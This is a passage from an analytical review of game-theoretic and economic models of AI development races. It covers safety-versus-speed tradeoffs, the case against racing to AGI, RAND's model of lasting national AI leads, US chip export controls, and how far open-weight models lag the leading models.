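In the 2013 game, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. Their two states compete for a dangerous military technology, and a state's probability of winning depends on its lead in performance and on the race's "decisiveness", $m$:

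$$\Pr(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{m k_i}}{e^{m k_i}+e^{m k_j}}$$

Here $k$ is capability minus safety, as before, and the $e$ in this formula is the mathematical constant. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning when $m=6$ and more than 99% when $m=50$. As $m$ grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches the gap divided by enmity, which is the earlier result.

Information about a rival now has two effects. States that discover a wide gap compete less, while states that discover a narrow one cut their precautions drastically. When luck plays a large part, cutting precautions gains a state little, so the first effect is stronger. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information when $m$ is below about 6. Above that, small advantages can decide the race, and secrecy is safer.

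They illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles without proof, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built quickly. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Their opposite case is Sputnik, a public demonstration by a rival that was only slightly ahead, which set off the space race. The paper has only one example for each combination of gap and information, so the examples do little to test the theory.

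The result also changes if losing teams can cause disasters. In a version where each state's tests contribute half of the danger, and neither state knows its own capability, an enmity of 0.9 leads both to choose 45% less safety than when only the winner matters. A state's precautions still set it back by the full amount in the race, but a reckless rival can undo half of their benefit.

Which gaps are dangerous also depends on whether the laggard can do damage. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a neck-and-neck race can be safer than one with a clear leader if enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable. Such a laggard can win only by deploying a system it does not yet understand, but it no longer needs to do so once it catches up. If the laggard has little chance of winning or little enmity, it waits, and the wider gap is safer. The rule of lead divided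 by enmity applies only to races in which the danger comes from the winner.

### Watching a rival over time

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a pause (0) to a full race (1), whereas the teams in the 2013 game choose their safety once. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a constant speed $g$ between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrinks at the lower rate $\beta$ with its rival's.

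In the simplest version, the hazard above the threshold has a constant value $\lambda$, and the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

- If $\lambda$ is below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, racing is an equilibrium, and the firms cannot keep to the threshold together for good.
- If $\lambda$ lies between that value and $(1-g)\alpha$, racing and "pacing", meaning advancing together at the speed of the threshold, are both equilibria.
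- If $\lambda$ is above $(1-g)\alpha$, pacing is an equilibrium and an all-out race is not.

With $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ and $g=0.5$, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between them, both firms would earn more if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone. In one calculation from this middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it races at once. The difference is small, but it is enough to make each firm race when it expects the other to.

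Suppose a firm can see its rival's models only when they are released, some time after they are built. A firm that stops pacing can then gain a lead before the other notices. When the hazard is in the middle range, pacing is an equilibrium only if this delay is short enough. When the hazard is high, pacing can be an equilibrium whatever the delay, although racing remains one too in this version with hidden models.

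Armstrong and colleagues warn that teams may be better off not knowing how close their rivals are, whereas Fudenberg and Koh recommend openness about internal models. They differ because the information has more uses when firms interact repeatedly. If firms choose only once, learning that a rival is close only gives a firm a reason to hurry. Over many rounds, the information also lets each firm check that the other is keeping its word, and the threat of a renewed race discourages cheating. Openness probably helps while there is still time to respond to a breach, and may hurt near the end of the race.

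### When safety research backfires

Better safety techniques should make any given system less dangerous, but they can also lead developers to build more dangerous ones. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. In their example with an enmity of 0.3 and one state ahead, both states always deploy the most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind waits, and above 20% the leader waits too.

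Safety research that reduced this risk from 18% to 16% would therefore make the whole race more dangerous. A much larger improvement would make it safer, because once both states deploy the powerful version, every further reduction in its risk helps. Safety research also makes the race safer when enmity is high, because the states would deploy the powerful version anyway.

Gan finds a milder form of this. If laboratories learned 25% more from safety research than in the baseline and did not change their pace, the probability of a disaster would fall from 75% to 63%. But they respond by raising the share of compute they put into capability research from 50% to 61%, so the probability falls only to 66%. In Gan's calculations, this reaction cancels between a quarter and a third of the benefit.

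In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress favours restraint. If $g$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example above, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller hazard is enough to sustain pacing. When the threshold moves quickly, firms that keep to it give up little growth and would gain less by racing. In these models, safety research does most good when it raises the speed at which developers can advance safely. If it only makes a reckless step somewhat less dangerous, developers move faster in response, which cancels part of the benefit.

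### Races in which the careless pay

All these games assume that a disaster hurts everyone. *To regulate or not (2019)* instead models damage that falls only on the developer responsible. It uses an evolutionary game, in which strategies that earn more become more common. Safe teams pay a cost to follow precautions and advance at speed 1. Unsafe teams avoid the cost and advance faster, but may suffer a setback that wipes out their own gains. The probability of the setback, $p$, rises with the share of rounds in which they ignored precautions.

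A simplified calculation shows why unsafe play can spread. Suppose unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones but lose their winnings to a disaster with probability $p$. Count only the prize, and measure it per unit of time, because a quicker race frees teams for the next one. Two safe teams that meet get half a prize each. Two unsafe teams get $0.75(1-p)$ each, so both would do better with precautions if $p$ is above 33%. But an unsafe team that meets a safe one gets $1.5(1-p)$, and the safe team gets nothing. A team that is equally likely to meet either kind averages 0.25 if it is safe and $1.125(1-p)$ if it is unsafe, so it does better with precautions only if $p$ is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, each team gains by skipping precautions, but all of them end up worse off than if all had taken them. Below 33%, a rule that imposed precautions would leave the teams worse off, although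 outsiders might still want one.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings (2020)* adds the possibility that customers find out when a team skips safety precautions. Teams also earn money from the market during the race, in proportion to their speed, but an unsafe team that is exposed earns nothing in that round. An unsafe team moving at 1.5 times the speed of a safe one takes 60% of the market they share, where a second safe team would take 50%. Leaving aside the cost of precautions and the final prize, exposure in one round out of six cancels that advantage. Imperfect monitoring can therefore change behaviour, but a large enough prize can outweigh the lost sales.

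Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put people in a similar race. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between a safe option that moved them one step and an unsafe one that moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised their own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

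The data supported neither of the experimenters' two preregistered predictions. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a separate test of their attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns among 338 participants, and the clearest was imitation. After a rival's unsafe move, the odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 80% for players who were level and had just played safe.

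Falling behind was also associated with more unsafe choices, the link described in the title, but the evidence for it is weaker. It was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). These exploratory results need a new experiment to confirm them, and volunteers in a short game have little in common with a company's board. The imitation result does fit the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh, where a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do.

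### Should a state try to win?

For governments, the question is whether to enter the race at all. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the case for racing before they attack it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means autonomous AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. The case for racing rests on four assumptions:

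- Developers could build AGI soon.
- A state that controls AGI while its competitors do not could dominate all the others.
- A country's security depends on who gains that power.
- Some other state is racing or probably will.

Given these assumptions, the choice looks like a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting no matter what the other does. In the paper's example, the first number is the payoff to the state choosing the row and the second is the payoff to its rival.

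| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Race | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Supporters add that AGI could cure diseases and raise incomes, so it is better to have it sooner. They also argue that slowing down would delay safety research, since researchers need advanced systems to study and may soon need them as assistants. And if AI starts to improve itself, a small lead could become a very large one.

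In the 2013 game, a leader with a wide lead can take full precautions and still win, so a careful state that pulls ahead could make the world safer. Stafford and colleagues note that a state may also want to deploy first to keep a more reckless rival from doing so. This is the best argument for racing because it does not depend on valuing victory for its own sake. But it holds only if the leader gains its lead through better chips or researchers without dropping precautions, the rival does not respond by becoming more reckless, and the lead lasts long enough to use.

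Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first object that the payoffs ignore the risks of the race itself. They list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something of comparable moral weight. AI with the wrong goals could take over. The winner could use obedient AI to dominate everyone else. Rivals could start a war to stop AGI from being finished. Rapid change could weaken societies until they collapse. People could gradually hand over decisions until they no longer control anything. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), which they cite, also covers the dangers of war and of misuse by the winner. If AGI would let its owner dominate other states, those states have a strong motive to attack before it is ready, so the assumption that makes winning attractive also makes the race more dangerous.

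Even one of these risks can change a state's best choice. Suppose a state that races alone has a probability $p$ of causing a disaster, which it values at 0. Its payoff falls from 4 to $4(1-p)$, which is less than the 3 it gets when both states hold back if $p$ is above 25%. Holding back is then the best reply to a rival that holds back, but racing is still the best reply to a rival that races, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a problem of trust. The paper's numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, so the 25% is an illustration, not an estimate.

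Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible. They argue that a state can influence its opponent through cooperation and perhaps deterrence, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. In 2025 they did not think a race to AGI had begun, despite rhetoric such as the American AI Action Plan, which has "Winning the Race" in its title. They also doubt that the first state to build AGI could dominate the others.

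*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race (2026)* adds that a race would leave less time for safety research, take resources away from it and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it. Officials who cannot accept second place might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. The 2013 game gives a way to judge that choice. A state that wins with safety $s$ gets $s$, and it gets $1-e$ if a rival wins with complete safety. It should therefore prefer to lose to a completely safe rival if its own risk of disaster, $1-s$, is greater than $e$. Accepting a 20% risk makes sense only if that rival's victory would be at least a fifth as bad as the disaster.

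This comparison assumes a careful rival. If the rival would run the same risk, losing gives $s(1-e)$, which is less than $s$ at any positive enmity, so racing looks better however large the risk. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on claims that the other side is reckless, which deserve at least as much scrutiny as claims about how terrible its victory would be.

### How laboratories have behaved

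There is little direct evidence on whether laboratories trade safety for speed. In one case, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured to a team working on the control of future, more capable systems. It disbanded the team in 2024 and, according to press reports that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, never fulfilled the promise. That fits the race models, but it would also fit a company that preferred to spend its chips on products regardless of its rivals.

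In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh record that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to make such a slowdown possible. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies from competition.

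One would expect such statements from firms in the middle range of the model, where everyone would earn more by pacing together but nobody wants to go first. They are weak evidence, however, because a company gives up nothing by supporting a general slowdown until the others agree to it.

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, it commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits, but sets no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much as before from speeding up.

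The audits could still reduce the danger by making laboratories put more compute into safety. Gan calculates that requiring every laboratory to put 25% of its compute into safety, instead of 5%, would lower the probability of a disaster from 75% to 54%, even though the laboratories would use all their remaining compute for capability research. Adding a common rule on research would lower the probability to about 4%. Such a large shift to research is hard to believe, since it leaves no compute for customers. The model allows it because a laboratory's payoff doesn't include income from customers. A real company needs that income, so it would probably speed up its research less, and the safety requirement would achieve more than Gan's figure suggests.

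In Gan's model, a laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule. If it cuts its research slightly from the racing level, its rivals do not change their pace. If it cuts research drastically, they slow down part of the way, because they too would suffer from a disaster and have less to fear from the laboratory that has dropped back. With more rivals or a smaller prize, they may speed up instead. Even if all the laboratories promised to slow down, each would gain by breaking the promise.

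## When does a national lead in AI last, and when does it close?

The argument for racing assumes that the state that builds AGI first will stay ahead. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, Sytsma (2026) models when that would be true.

In an online summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma points out that Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors both faded as rivals copied the technology. A lead in AI could last if it helps the leader stay ahead, for example by speeding up research on the next system or bringing in money for more chips. Sytsma calls this a "decisive economic advantage" when such effects keep widening the lead until the follower cannot restore the balance in any useful time. The term covers only income, and the model does not address whether a richer bloc could also dominate others by force.

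### Three gaps between two blocs

The model has a leader and a follower, which can be single countries or groups of allies. Each makes one all-purpose product from capital, human work and AI work, and AI can do any job that a person can. Sytsma follows three differences between the blocs:

- The technology gap, $x$, is the difference in how much a unit of work produces.
- The deployment gap, $z$, is the difference in how much AI adds to the supply of work.
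- The hardware gap, $h$, is the difference in the capacity to run AI.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. Suppose the leader runs three AI workers per person, the follower runs one, and each AI worker does as much as a human. Counting the person's own work, the leader has four units of work per person and the follower has two, so $z = \ln(4/2) \approx 0.7$. A gap of 0 means parity, and a gap of 4.6 means that the leader has 100 times as much. As a gap doubles from 0.5 to 1, 2 and 4, the ratio rises from 1.6 to 2.7, 7.4 and 55.

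Three equations give the change in each gap per year:

$$\dot x = \phi + \lambda_x x + \beta\,\min(z,h)$$

$$\dot z = \xi + \rho x + \lambda_z z - \tau\,\max(z-h,\,0)$$

$$\dot h = \psi + \mu y + \lambda_h h$$

The terms $\phi$, $\xi$ and $\psi$ represent the leader's head start, which fades after 3 to 24 months. The other terms then determine what happens to the lead.

Each $\lambda$ describes how the size of a gap affects its growth. These symbols are unrelated to those in Jones's equation. If $\lambda$ is negative, the gap shrinks as the follower copies, hires and invests. A value of −0.15 halves a gap every 4.6 years if nothing else affects it.

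The remaining letters link the gaps to one another. $\beta$ measures how much a bloc learns about improving AI from using it, and $\rho$ measures how much more AI a bloc uses as its AI improves. The income gap is $y$, and $\mu$ measures how far extra income turns into extra hardware. If the deployment gap outgrows the hardware gap, the leader wants to run more AI than its chips allow. The term with $\tau$ then limits deployment, so the leader learns only from the AI it can run.

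When investment responds quickly to higher productivity, the income gap is $x+z$ while chips are plentiful and $x+h$ when they run short. When investment responds slowly, the gap opens later because factories and equipment take years to catch up. If chips are plentiful, this delay does not stop the gap from widening.

### How a lead can feed itself

The first route to lasting dominance is a positive $\lambda_x$, which means that the leader's better AI speeds up its research by more than the follower can recover through copying. With $\lambda_x = 0.1$, the technology gap doubles about every seven years even if neither bloc puts its AI to use. Only the part of the core feedback loop that benefits the leader alone has this effect, because speeding up both blocs equally would not change the gap.

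The second route, which Sytsma calls the development flywheel, works even when the follower steadily catches up in technology. The leader deploys more AI, learns from using it, improves it, and so deploys still more. To see when this is strong enough, assume that the head start has faded and chips are plentiful. Let $a$ and $b$ be the rates at which the technology and deployment gaps decay, so that $a=-\lambda_x$ and $b=-\lambda_z$. Then

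$$\dot x = \beta z - a x, \qquad \dot z = \rho x - b z.$$

The technology gap grows if $\beta z > a x$, which means that $z/x$ is above $a/\beta$. The deployment gap grows if $\rho x > b z$, which means that $z/x$ is below $\rho/b$. Both gaps can grow at once only if some ratio meets both conditions, so $a/\beta$ must be smaller than $\rho/b$. Multiplying out gives

$$\beta\rho > ab.$$

If this holds, the ratio of the two gaps settles between those limits and both gaps keep growing. Otherwise at least one gap is always shrinking, which eventually makes the other shrink too. A single strong link is not enough to sustain the lead, which still closes if AI improves quickly with use ($\beta$ is high) but better AI hardly increases its use ($\rho$ is near zero).

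A third route opens when chips are scarce. Income from AI pays for hardware, the hardware lets the leader run and learn from more AI, and better AI brings in more income. The same reasoning applies, with $\mu$ in place of $\rho$. If the hardware gap decays at the rate $c=-\lambda_h$, the lead widens when

$$\beta\mu > a(c-\mu).$$

A lead in hardware decays at rate $c-\mu$ rather than $c$ because it raises income on its own, and some of that income buys more hardware.

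### The same lead with and without spare chips

Sytsma's "stable gap" example shows how much depends on chips. All three gaps decay at 0.15 a year, with $\beta=0.2$, $\rho=0.4$ and $\mu=0.05$. The table applies both conditions, which is valid if investment responds quickly.

| | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the loop | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 |
| Strength of the decay | 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 | 0.15 × (0.15 − 0.05) = 0.015 |
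| Result | The lead widens | The lead closes |
| Long-run speed | Doubles every 5.2 years | Halves every 32 years |

With plentiful hardware, a leader with 1.6 times the follower's income would have about 55 times as much after three doublings, or roughly 16 years. With scarce hardware, the same lead would take 32 years to fall to 1.3 times. In the model, the gap is closing, but so slowly that officials in the follower's government might not notice.

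Hardware does run short in this example. If all three gaps start equal, the deployment gap at first grows at 25% a year, while the hardware gap shrinks by 5%. The leader soon wants to use more AI than its chips can run, so the right-hand column applies. This agrees with Sytsma's simulation of the example, in which the lead persists for 20 years without exploding.

Suppose instead that the leader had all the chips it wanted. Its lead would keep widening unless the technology gap decayed faster than 0.08 ÷ 0.15 = 0.53 a year, a half-life of less than 1.3 years. The fastest decay in Sytsma's simulations is 0.30 a year, a half-life of 2.3 years, so copying alone would not stop the lead from widening in this example at any decay rate in that range.

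The limit of 0.30 comes from estimates of how fast ordinary research loses its value, typically about 15% a year. Those estimates may be too low for AI, especially if developers publish their models' weights. But $x$ also includes how productively a whole economy uses the technology, which a follower cannot copy by downloading weights.

### Four thousand runs

Nobody has measured most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random. Investment is either quick or slow, and the head start lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, which gives eight combinations of 500 runs each. Each run covers 20 years. Sytsma calls a result extreme when the leader ends up with at least 100 times the follower's income. If the two started with equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for all 20 years to reach that ratio.

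Some of the ranges rest on historical evidence. The rate at which the deployment gap decays comes from the spread of smartphones, and the rate for hardware from the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres. The range for $\mu$ runs from roughly today's spending on cloud infrastructure (a few tenths of a per cent of world output) to 10%, a mobilisation on a wartime scale. There is no precedent for $\beta$ or $\rho$, so Sytsma let both vary from 0 to 1.

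Sytsma's upper limit for $\lambda_x$ rests on several guesses. The efficiency of AI software has been doubling about every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year. Sytsma assumes that automated research would quadruple this rate, that half of software progress counts towards the technology gap, and that a quarter of the extra growth stays with the leader. That gives 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5.

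The table shows the share of runs that reached the hundredfold gap.

| Length of the head start | Quick investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A longer head start makes extreme results more common, but it hardly changes how often the lead closes. In every combination, between 20% and 24% of the runs converge. In another 16% to 38%, depending on the combination, the conditions for divergence hold but the gap stays below a hundredfold. In these runs, the leader has on average only about 1.3 times the follower's income after 20 years.

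The hundredfold gap was reached in 2,024 runs, or 51%. Of these, 1,942 had a positive $\lambda_x$, 80 depended on the loop from income to hardware, and two depended on the flywheel alone. According to the summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-improving technology and 14.5 years without it, and the fastest runs took about three years.

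These shares depend heavily on the range chosen for $\lambda_x$. Sytsma drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 62.5% of the draws, or 2,500 runs. About 78% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the 1,500 or so runs in which the technology gap decayed. Someone who gives self-improving technology (a positive $\lambda_x$) a 10% chance would therefore expect a hundredfold gap in about 13% of cases, not 51%. The figures in the table are results of the model's assumptions, not estimates of the probability that the first country to build AGI will dominate the rest.

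The flywheel rarely makes a lead last because deployment outgrows the supply of chips, after which the lead depends on reinvestment in hardware. Sytsma attributes this rarity partly to the flywheel's narrow conditions, but about 86% of the draws with a decaying technology gap satisfy the condition $\beta\rho > ab$. So among the routes to a lasting lead that do not need self-improving technology, the supply of chips matters more than how quickly AI learns from use.

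### What a follower could do

Sytsma next took the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap and let the follower respond once the leader had five times the follower's income. In "full-stack denial", the follower slows the leader's research and its expansion of hardware. In "ecosystem containment", the follower keeps the leader's AI out of other markets, for example through technical standards and procurement rules. Each response has weak, medium and strong versions. The table shows how often each response kept the gap below a hundredfold for the full 20 years.

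| Response | Self-improving technology: weak / medium / strong | Other routes: weak / medium / strong |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 3% / 6% / 12% | 30% / 68% / 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.3% / 0.6% / 0.8% | 10% / 15% / 19% |

Denial fails against self-improving technology because it acts mostly on deployment and hardware, while the lead is growing in research. Even strong denial lowers $\lambda_x$ by only 0.06. If $\lambda_x$ was 0.25, it falls to 0.19, and the technology gap on its own doubles every 3.6 years instead of every 2.8.

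Denial works better on the other routes because it weakens several links of one loop at once. One of Sytsma's examples has a strong flywheel, with gaps that decay at 0.2 a year, $\beta$ of 0.9 and $\mu$ of 0.1. When chips are scarce in this example, the logarithmic gap grows by about 15% a year in the long run. Medium denial cuts that to between 5% and 6%, and strong denial to less than 1%. But the percentages for the other routes come from only about 80 runs.

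Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This seems right for self-improving technology, where strong denial prevents about a quarter of the extreme results if the follower applies it early enough, but only 12% if it starts at the fivefold gap. The conclusion is less convincing for the other routes, where weak denial prevents 30% and strong denial 93%, and strong denial works about equally well from several of the earlier starting points. The follower also has to know which route it faces, and Sytsma leaves open how it could restrict the hardware supply of a bloc five times as rich.

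### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out misuse and loss of control and assumes that AI does what its operators want, so a bloc that rushes ahead suffers no harm from neglecting safety. In reality, a lead that lasts in the model could end in a disaster that hurts both sides. Gan's model includes that danger but leaves out national economies, so neither model can show whether a state would gain from racing once those risks are included.

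The model also leaves out trade between the two blocs, except for trade in capital in one special case. A follower that could rent the leader's AI might become much richer while falling further behind in relative terms, and might invest less in its own AI. The model does not include other countries or alliances either.

The model's prediction of a permanent lead also depends on its parameters staying fixed. In the model, a follower that is 50 times poorer copies at the same rate as one that is 10% poorer. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap would become very large but would not grow forever. The result depends less on the assumption that AI can replace people completely. In a version where humans remain useful, more AI brings diminishing returns while it is still scarce, which changes how soon dominance appears but does not rule it out.

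In addition, every run gives the whole head start to the same bloc, so the simulations do not cover a case where one country leads in technology and the other in deployment. The summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* suggests that China's ability to deploy technology and build infrastructure on a large scale could give it an advantage even without the best models.

### Other models of rivalry between states

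*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) reaches a different conclusion about the follower's chances. It compares China and the United States using an agent-based model, which simulates many individual decision-makers and adds up the results. In the simulation, the United States keeps its lead in output as long as AI assists human workers, because it has better computing infrastructure and more experienced companies. Once AI produces goods and services independently, growth depends mainly on the number and ability of AI agents. China then narrows the gap and, under some conditions, overtakes the United States.

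AI that works independently therefore helps the follower in this simulation, while in RAND's model it lets a lead compound. The results differ because in the simulation China's AI agents multiply and improve rapidly. In RAND's model, deployment depends on hardware and hardware depends on income, so a poorer bloc finds it hard to sustain such growth. Which result is more plausible depends on whether China can build the computing capacity to run all those agents.

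*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models national AI growth with a diagram of causes and effects, without equations. A country needs chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. When demand for AI creates a shortage of one of them, the country invests, and new capacity arrives after a delay. If it arrives too late, demand falls. A country with plenty of chips can therefore stall for lack of electricity. Clancy and Naugle expect growth to follow an S-shaped curve, fast at first and then slowing as domestic and foreign supplies run out.

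This is a useful correction to RAND's model, which represents all hardware with one number. If the leader reaches its limits first, the follower has time to catch up, and a widening gap can start to close. But Clancy and Naugle have not yet turned the diagram into a simulation, and they leave out efficiency improvements, which would let a country do more with the same electricity.

In the model, each country can also damage the other's supplies. On 1 March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. A hardware lead may be less secure than its size suggests if the hardware is concentrated in a few large buildings.

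Root's (2026) *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* also models a game that ends in sabotage. The United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but in a single round each does better by sabotaging the other. A single round lacks the repeated dealings that sustain cooperation in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that merely expecting an overwhelming and lasting lead makes an all-out race more dangerous. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient, as nuclear powers made their forces able to survive a first strike. Misreading Sytsma's 51% could therefore do harm even if no lead lasted.

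### Chip controls and the gap between the United States and China

The United States is trying to preserve its hardware lead. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), it first restricted particular companies, then in October 2022 restricted the chips used for frontier AI in general. It tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024.

These controls resemble Sytsma's full-stack denial, but Sytsma tested denial by the follower against the leader, so the 93% does not apply to them. In the model, export restrictions by the leader most directly slow the follower's hardware catch-up. In the "stable gap" example with scarce hardware, the lead closes as long as the hardware gap has a half-life of less than 5.9 years. Controls that lengthened the half-life from 4.6 years to more than 5.9 would make the lead slowly widen instead.

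The follower may also respond by learning to do more with fewer chips. If controls lengthen the half-life of the hardware gap to 6.9 years, but the search for efficient methods shortens the half-life of the technology gap from 4.6 years to less than 3.5, the lead still closes. Controls help the leader only if they slow the follower's supply of chips by more than they speed up its software.

There is some evidence of such a response. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia's H800, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market to comply with American rules. The release of R1 in January 2025 convinced many observers that China could keep up at the frontier. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* suggests that scarcity may have increased the value of models that people can run and adapt locally. But research has found that most gains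 in algorithmic efficiency themselves depend on compute, which limits how far a country can get by using compute more efficiently. Sytsma adds that matching the best models does not close the gaps in deployment and infrastructure.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) argues that export controls are unlikely to preserve a lead for long, and that investment in frontier research is more likely to do so. Britain restricted exports of textile machinery and know-how during the Industrial Revolution, but rivals in America and continental Europe acquired the technology anyway. This is good evidence that such controls are hard to enforce. It is weaker evidence that a lead in AI would close if AI speeds up its own development, since looms did not help to design better looms.

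American policy has also changed direction more than once. In January 2026, the government moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exports of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to eligible Chinese customers, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* takes such loosening as a sign that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

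On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in foreign data centres, which the earlier controls did not prevent. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies from China and other restricted countries access to more computing power than about 750 H100 chips provide. Exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need licences, with an exception for American companies that report on their use.

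In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access to AI chips could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If US restrictions cut off the whole quarter, the hardware gap would widen by about 0.29 in logarithms, or a third as a ratio. This one-time increase would make the lead last only if the restrictions also slowed China's later growth in capacity, and China may replace the lost chips with its own or with smuggled ones. Singh also reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow them to buy. If that is true, Chinese laboratories' performance under the controls partly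 reflects their success in evading them.

As *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out, controls also cannot stop a laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained, though they may slow the training of the next Chinese model.

NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures in the week of the new rule. China had suspended a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the suspension was due to expire later in November. Such a ban would be closer to the denial that Sytsma simulated, because the follower would be restricting the leader's supplies.

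## How fast do open-weight releases spread capabilities, and what does that do to risk?

Export controls can slow the training of a model, but governments cannot recall a model once its weights are public. The effect of a release depends largely on how far the model lags behind the best closed models. Most estimates from 2026 put the lag between three and eight months.

### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the world's leading models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Each day's lag is the time since the last day on which the world's leading model was not significantly better than the best open-weight model now available.

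The estimated lag depends heavily on the definition of "significantly better". Scores are uncertain, so the researchers recalculate the index many times from random resamples of the test results. They count an open model as having caught up with an older leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. If they required a higher score outright, the average lag would be six months.

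For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. That is slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18 November 2025 (153.5), so on the scores alone it was at least five months behind. But its true score could plausibly be anywhere from 148.4 to 159.3, which overlaps widely with the range for Gemini 3 Pro. The two may therefore count as level under the 5% rule, which would give a shorter lag.

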